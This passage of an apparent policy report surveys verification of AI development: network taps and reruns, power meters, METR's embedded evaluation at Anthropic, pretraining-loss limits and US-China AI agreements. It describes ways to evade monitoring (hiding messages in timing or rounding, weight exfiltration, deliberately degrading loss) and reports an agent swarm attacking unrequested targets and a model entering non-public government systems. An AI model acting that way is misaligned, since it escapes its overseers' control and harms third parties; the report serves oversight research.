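Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the capturing stage in detail. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would hash all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would also replace the features of each message that a host could use to hide information, such as its timing and the random numbers in its header. The two sides would generate the replacement numbers together, so neither could choose them. An optical splitter would give the host a copy of everything the device sent to the monitor, so the host could confirm that the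 monitor received only hashes. As a result, neither side would have to trust a processor the other had built. The team has designed the device but not built it, and expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Random sampling keeps the monitor's workload small. If 0.1 per cent of the host's records are false, 3,200 random challenges will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^3,200, or 0.96, provided that rerunning a false record always exposes it. This probability is the same for a data centre of any size. If only one record in a million is false, it falls to 0.3 per cent. Repeated cheating is easier to catch. If 0.01 per cent of each day's records were false, 3,200 challenges a day would catch the cheat with probability 0.27 on the first day and 0.96 within ten days. Unlike repeated satellite searches for the same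 underground site, the daily samples are independent, because the monitor draws new records each time.

A tap at the edge of a data centre makes it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it does not stop the work. A host could train a model inside and would be caught only when it tried to use the model or move it elsewhere. Taps closer to the chips would reveal more. Baker and colleagues consider taps on individual chips very difficult to install, and taps between servers easier but less informative. The gateway also cannot remove messages hidden in the wording of users' requests, so instructions could still get into the data centre.

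### Making the reruns match

Rerunning the work proves little if an honest rerun can give a different answer. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. AI chips add many numbers at once, and the order can vary with the software and the number of requests the chip handles together. A cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding or use the last digits to hide a message.

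Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Two inference programs gave identical results every time if the chip type, software, number format and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. Most of these conditions rarely change while a model is running, so the host would need to record only one extra number for each pass through the model. Results did vary for some compressed models that used a particular routine, but switching to another routine solved the problem in the case Cankaya examined. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip, and did so for a complete pass through one small model. A monitor might therefore not need the same chips as the host.

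Approximate matching also gives some protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely the declared model was to produce each recorded answer and flags the unlikely ones. In a test on one open model, this limited hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with false alarms on 0.01 per cent of the output. At that limit, smuggling a one-terabyte model out of a site that sends out one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

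*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two companies that are building test systems. The engineering firm Amodo is combining network taps on a rack of H200s with approximate matching, and is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This independence matters because designers rarely think of every way to defeat their own system.

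### Three claims that a host could prove

The simplest useful claim to verify is that a site runs only inference. A monitor can check power readings for signs of training, and can rerun declared inference to check that it accounts for all of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest also confirming that approved model weights or random data fill most of the cluster's memory at a given moment, which would leave little room for a training run.

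A host could also claim that it runs only a model that has passed certain tests. To check this, the monitor reruns recorded requests on the approved model and compares the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the host commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. This can detect a substantially different model but may miss a small change to the approved one. Cankaya's system overview addresses a violation that is harder to detect, in which the host runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A rerun could catch this only if the sealed computer also assessed the content of the requests and answers.

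The most demanding claim to verify is that a training run used the agreed code and data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking this by sampling. The host records hashes of the model at regular points, and the monitor chooses a few steps in a few layers to rerun. The rerun uses trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents secret from the machine's owner and can certify which program it ran. The hardware confirms that the starting data match the recorded hashes and repeats the calculation, and the check fails if the results differ by more than a small tolerance. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead has the developer keep a tamper-evident chain of records, which can show whether a particular piece of data was used in training and that no undeclared updates were made. Either method can confirm an account of the declared run but cannot rule out a different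 run on other chips, so a monitor would still need taps, power meters or a full account of each chip's time.

Code can also match its hash and still break the rules. To catch this, *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside trusted hardware, where it reads the hidden code and answers the monitor's questions about it. In tests on a different kind of code from what a monitor would check, the auditor correctly distinguished compliant programs from non-compliant ones. Auditors that run entirely inside the hardware have to be small models. A more capable auditor would run on its developer's servers, so the host would have to trust the developer with some of the code.

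### What the checks still reveal

Each check reveals more than the fact it is meant to verify. A facility meter shows how heavily the site is being used and when. Kimpson and colleagues note that the beat of a run depends on the model's size, how the developer divides the work, and the hardware, so a rival who detected a run would also gain clues about all three.

A probe on a chip could reveal much more than whether it is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. A government that installed probes to detect training could therefore also use them to spy. A probe that takes fewer readings should expose less. Cutting the rate from ten million readings a second to about 39,000 hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, but the study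 did not measure whether it also reduced what the probe could expose.

Hashes hide the content of messages, but a stream of them could still show how busy a site is. The current design of the lightweight proofs of inference may reveal some of the model's internal calculations or even its parameters. Their designers plan to add zero-knowledge techniques, which prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

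Even a zero-knowledge system discloses some information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial AI service ran the declared model, lists exactly what its proofs disclose. Commercial services already return much of this, such as the answer, the length of the model's hidden reasoning and the timing of the reply. The proofs also disclose when the company updates its models, an upper limit on the models' size and when the service is down. They conceal the total number of requests, which requests the system processed together and which machines handled them. Daley warns that patterns of outages could reveal to a rival how reliable a country's computing is.

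Agentic Witnessing passes on only certified answers and keeps the code hidden. A rival could still learn a lot from one well-chosen question, such as whether the code supports a military system, and repeated sessions would reveal more.

Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six verification tasks, but these were too narrow to show how much a treaty's checks would reveal. Daley wants both tests in which a rival asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other intelligence, and limits on how long monitors may keep the data. Until such tests exist, a security service has no good basis for estimating how much a monitor would learn over several years.

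### From test racks to national fleets

The table gives the assurance in each result and the kind of test behind it.

| Check | Violation | Chance and time of detection | What else it reveals | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Undisguised training on a site that declares inference | 96 to 100% within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | The site's workload and the beat of the run | Simulated sites |
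| Facility power meter | Mixed-step training | 44% within an hour, 87% within a day, with about 0.1% false alarms per run | The same | Simulated sites; cost to the cheat measured on one chip |
| Current probe | Training on one chip, under the four tested disguises | At least 98% in five seconds, with the rule for update dips | Possibly the model's structure, weights or users' text | One H200 |
| Taps and reruns | False entries in 0.1% of records | 96% after 3,200 challenges | Volume of traffic, and the agreed verdict | Calculation only |

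None of these figures describes a country's data centres. All the simulated sites followed one model of power use, and the team's model of inference has not been compared with measurements from a real site. The probe results come from one chip, although similar results from chips' own readings give some reason to think the method would work on other hardware. Amodo and Lucid are working with racks, while the gateway proposal is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more.

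If the 97 per cent accuracy held at a site with 100,000 chips, the classifier would mislabel about 3,000 of them in each round of readings, so monitors would have to look for patterns across chips instead of investigating each one. Facility meters scale better. If a country had 1,000 metered sites, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about one false alarm in each round of day-long tests. A government would still need a way to settle each alarm without treating it as an accusation.

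When a rerun doesn't match the original result, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but routinely excusing faults could let a party disguise cheating as error. Cankaya's system overview therefore recommends testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and an agreed series of increasingly detailed investigations.

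### What the host installs, exposes and trusts

Ranked from the lightest demands on the host to the heaviest, the designs are as follows.

| Design | What the host installs | What the host exposes | Who has to trust what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' own readings | Reporting software | Power, temperature and activity of each chip | The monitor has to trust the host's software |
| Facility power meter | Meters on the supply, and on any large battery | The site's workload over time | The host has to trust that the meter sends nothing else; the monitor, that nobody has tampered with it |
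| Current probes | A probe for each chip, probably with monitors on site | Signals that may carry details of the model | The host has to trust whoever handles the recordings |
| Taps and reruns | Taps, storage for all the captured traffic, a sealed computer and constant physical security | Hashes and agreed verdicts | Each side trusts only the processors it makes; both rely on the guards, cabling and seals |
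| Trusted hardware in the chips | New or modified chips | Narrow certified answers | Both have to trust the chip's design and manufacture |

The bottom two designs expose the least information for each question they answer, but they require the most equipment and trust. A government that objects mainly to disclosure might therefore prefer them, even though they take the longest to install.

Taps and reruns are the more realistic approach in the near term because they would work with existing chips. Cankaya wants to have them in place within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware they monitor. But guards and sensors would have to watch who enters the building and which devices they touch, and check whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals. A host that accepted taps to keep inspectors away from its code would therefore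 still have foreign monitoring inside its data centre.

Trusted hardware would need less guarding if both sides had confidence in it. Ansari describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, using less than 1 per cent of its transistors, and another that puts a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof case. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that proper metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. The rival governments would also have to trust the chip factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to prove that a capable state had not tampered with a chip.

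## Trials of outside access to AI companies

Power meters and network taps are still being tested, but outsiders have already worked inside an AI company. In August 2026, staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California that tests advanced AI models, began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic invited them and could delete any non-public information from what they published. These terms are easy for a company to accept, so the visit offers evidence of how much evaluators can learn from a politically acceptable check, and how much of that reaches everyone else.

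### Amodei's plan and what followed

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

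He called for "pacing", under which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models.
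2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require them of its competitors. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: this requirement, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still rejected a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

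Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described employee-like access for the evaluator METR, a role for another evaluator, SecureBio, and early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

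### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, about half a person-year, and included some fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic also shared figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

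METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that progress on an index combining scores from many tests had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was.

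The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

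METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and to freely state its broadest conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The unredacted text might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

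On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August about these risks. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A public verdict with private grounds

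Readers of the assessment can see METR's verdict but cannot check most of the reasoning behind it, and the published figures leave the most important number very uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it.

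An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2, so it allows either conclusion. If the margin of error grew in proportion to the estimate, the estimate would have to be about 2.5 for the lower end of the interval to reach 2. The public evidence could therefore confirm only a large overshoot, although the evaluators may be able to identify a smaller one from what they saw.

Access to Anthropic's private text also exposed a gap between its public and private accounts that outsiders could not otherwise have found. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed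 two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In an earlier review with less access, METR (2026) examined the February version of Anthropic's risk report and some additional non-public material. It found that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to support the company's conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it had to rely on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. By autumn, METR could make its own estimate from internal data.

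Redaction was one of the concessions made for that improvement. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have granted the same access with fewer redactions. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer but accepted them if the report required them, and suggested that the US Congress obtain the full text, by subpoena if necessary.

Redactions do more harm when the evaluator is worse at recognising violations, which is also when readers have less reason to trust it. For an evaluator to report a violation, it has to receive the evidence, recognise what the evidence means, and be free to publish its conclusion. If, purely for illustration, the probabilities of these steps are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, there is a 0.61 chance that the public learns of the violation. If outside experts could also read the evidence, and caught half of what the evaluator failed to recognise, the chance would rise to 0.68. If the evaluator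 recognised only 40 per cent of the violations it had evidence of, the same outside scrutiny would raise the chance from 0.30 to 0.53.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gives several reasons to distrust METR in that role. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for a regulator.

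METR's finances partly answer this criticism. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In November, after Gyges wrote, METR contradicted the emphasis of Anthropic's public statement and told readers how much was missing, which also counts in its favour. However, METR can publish a warning but still has no authority to make Anthropic act on it.

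A company's unsupported word gives even less assurance. In late November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Nobody has measured how likely any of these checks is to catch a violation, but they differ in what they could catch and how quickly.

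| Check | What it could catch | Time taken | What it reveals besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement about its own pause | Nothing that the company chose to hide | About two months from the pause to the announcement | The fact of the pause |
| METR's review of the February risk report | Weak arguments and misreported evidence | About three months from the report to the review | Some non-public material, to METR |
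| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | Acceleration far above the threshold; differences between private and public accounts | 113 days from the mid-July models to the published finding | Training data, computing use and forecasts, to METR; the pace of unreleased models, to everyone |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in about seven months. A warning this late could still help regulators understand a trend, but a competitor would have lost much of its time to respond to a breakout.

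### Limiting pretraining loss

Evaluators can measure a quantity accurately and still miss the danger if it is the wrong quantity. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a candidate that companies already track. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts:

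loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the right token. When the loss reached about 0.76, or a probability of 0.47, models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

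Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

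The proposal has attractions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss is still a useful measure of progress, while many tests have become obsolete. Loss also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, which a limit on computing power would miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to show that progress changed abruptly. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

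Some of that change may be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. Precision matters when a limit is near, because at the recent rate an error of 0.01 in the loss equals about three weeks of progress.

### Kaplan's objections

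Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that improves a model by rewarding good outputs. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica cites a wider gap between GPT-4o and o3, a later model with roughly the same loss and a score of 149. Under a limit on loss, all three would have counted as equally capable. The limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning,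 which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend.

Companies also measure loss on different text and divide text into tokens differently, so their numbers are not comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second model appears to have fallen below a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would reach a common limit sooner. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this distortion.

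Kaplan's remaining worry is that companies could keep looking for better training methods while they waited, then use them all at once when the limit rose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this an overhang and add that somebody could leak or steal the unused methods. They accept that nearly every way of slowing AI, including the limits on research computing that Larsen helped to design, creates some overhang.

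Larsen and colleagues also explain how a company under a limit could cheat by making its model look worse than it is. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have an infinite loss as soon as a Z appeared, even if it predicted everything else well. Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one might pass. If a model gave the right token a hundredth of its proper probability one time in a hundred, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046, which would hide three and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

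To catch such tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Although companies could state the limit as a single number, verifying it would therefore require some of the most intrusive checks available. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard could improve over time.

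### Limiting computing power instead

Kaplan also gave figures that weaken the case for the usual alternative of relying on training compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In recent years, better algorithms have contributed more to capability growth than additional computing has, although Kaplan thinks computing may still be the most important resource for AI research.

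A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of those models, even with perfect enforcement. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, uses this threshold to define a frontier model. Regulators could lower it to 10^25, the European Union's current threshold, but any fixed number would again become less effective as algorithms improved.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. If an outside monitor's estimate is three times the true figure, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations appears to use 1.5 × 10^26, and the monitor accuses a company that has followed the rule. Correcting the estimate also requires access to the company's records.

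Researchers have suggested watching the development process instead of any one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for outside evaluators to monitor: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The division of computing is the easiest of these to turn into a limit, but someone has to define which work counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than leave out real capability research. Counting everything a company does would be simplest to check, but it would exempt no computing for safety work.

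Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little computing as negligible. That could be a serious omission, since the estimate Scher cites suggests small clusters produce many algorithmic innovations. Evaluators who talk to researchers might hear of such work, but it would hardly show up in a log of chip time.

### Grades of audit

How much a reader can rely on any of these measures depends on how deeply the auditor has looked. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

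| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company; findings mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems and processes assessed | Not yet feasible |
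| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work has some features of AAL-2, since METR used internal data and interviews and corrected the company's own account. But the work addressed only one question, and a single visit cannot cover an organisation's security, safeguards and decision-making.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, because these can cause harm without reaching customers. Outsiders can test a public model as often as they like, and methods for checking which version a company is serving could extend this testing. For an internal model, they have only the company's word unless one of them has access. In Anthropic's case, recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at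 public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies update models or users change their behaviour. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would cover fast-changing systems, and a serious incident or new release would trigger another review.

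One proposal for protecting confidential information is to give different readers different versions of an audit report. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators would see everything. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors. If these rules had applied to Anthropic, a regulator could have checked METR's reasoning without showing it to competitors.

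### From companies to rival states

Anthropic's experience shows treaty designers what evaluators asked for, how long the work took, and that a host may allow a verdict to be released while withholding most of the evidence. Designers can also use it to roughly estimate staffing. If a treaty covered ten developers and required answers to five questions about each every quarter, and each question took as much work as METR's, it would need about 125 evaluators working almost continuously.

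Outside access would be much harder between rival states. METR does not build competing models, so what it learned gave Anthropic's competitors no advantage. An American inspector in China, or a Chinese inspector in the United States, would work for the competitor. Anthropic deleted evidence because it might speed up other developers. A government would have the same reason to delete evidence, and would also have military secrets to protect.

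Using METR as a go-between would resemble the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest, but both sides would have to trust it. Beijing is unlikely to accept findings from a California non-profit whose staff are friends with people at American AI companies, and Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese evaluator. Companies and auditors can also rely on confidentiality agreements that a court will enforce, whereas two governments have no such court and no regulator above them to read the full report.

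Evaluators inside a company also see mainly what its staff show them. A government that wanted to cheat could put the forbidden project in another building, under another organisation, and admit evaluators only to the declared site. A treaty would therefore need the highest audit level, which would rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that this level was out of reach.

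The trials are probably more informative about what states would refuse than about what they would accept. Anthropic volunteered, and its chief executive had publicly argued for outside checks. If it still would not let its competitors read the evidence, a government that had to be persuaded to accept inspections is unlikely to show its own evidence to a rival.

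## What governments have accepted and refused in AI so far

Anthropic let outsiders in by choice, but governments bargaining with a rival have been more cautious. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, hold regular talks and keep people in charge of major military action, but they published no way for either side to check the other's compliance. A modest monitoring measure, a location check for exported chips, reached the stage of draft laws, and both Beijing and the company that makes the chips objected. These cases are better evidence of what governments will accept than a drafter's guess, but there are few of them and the parties seldom give all their reasons.

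### The incident channel and the dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (July 2026) reported that former American officials thought such talks would show Washington something of Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That possibility gives Beijing a reason to say little in the talks.

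On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for a summit in Washington that week. The US proposed a "notification mechanism", through which each country would warn the other of an AI incident serious enough to threaten national security. According to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, neither side disclosed what would trigger a warning, and the official Chinese account of the meeting left open whether Beijing had accepted the idea. Four days later, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted the Chinese commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, which also cover tariffs.

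Both leaders approved the channel at the summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are almost identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used the same wording with "AI" in place of "SI". The texts differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised by November and Beijing in November.

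Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. That was still true in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

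The missing threshold matters in cases like one OpenAI has disclosed. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, the published terms do not make clear whether China would have to warn the United States.

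The channel does not help catch a government that hides an incident, because the other side would still have to learn of it from a victim, a journalist or its own spies. It is more useful when a government wants to explain an accident. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes cites, worries that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A prompt warning would reduce that danger if the recipient believed it.

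The warning also has to reach the other government. The United States and China have had a military hotline since 2008, but it allows 48 hours for a response, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up. When the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. A response two days later would be of little use against a swarm of AI agents like the one Amodei fears.

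In remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. China's public summary had not listed these topics. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the promised exchange, so the Shenzhen meeting may have taken its place. An exchange of testing methods would reveal little, because neither government would see the other's models or results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information like this, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

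### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans would always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is narrower and would not cover smaller actions. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

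It extends an earlier understanding from Lima in November 2024, when, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neither understanding came with a published check, and it is hard to see how one would work. A satellite could not detect whether an officer approved a strike, and an inspector would need access to command systems, which are among a country's most closely guarded secrets. A country could also change the software after the inspector left. The understanding is a rule about conduct instead of capability, the kind that Vaynman and Volpe suggested for AI.

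A government can accept such a rule without verification if it would follow the rule anyway. Commanders have their own reasons to keep a machine from starting a war. Bessent made a similar point when he said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Self-interest would not protect a limit on training, because each side expects to gain by breaking it in secret.

| Accepted in 2026 | What each side promised | What it would take to check |
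|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | To warn the other of serious AI incidents | Independent knowledge of incidents inside the other country |
| Dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Nothing beyond attending, since there is no rule to break |
| Exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expects | To describe how it tests models before release | Access to the tests and to the models |
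| Shenzhen understanding, in Bessent's account | To keep humans involved in major military action | Access to command systems and records of decisions |

### The dispute over chip location checks

American lawmakers wanted to know whether AI chips sold abroad stayed where buyers had promised to keep them, a narrower aim than a treaty. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a means of verifying location on export-controlled AI chips. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up elsewhere or showed signs of tampering. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location features.

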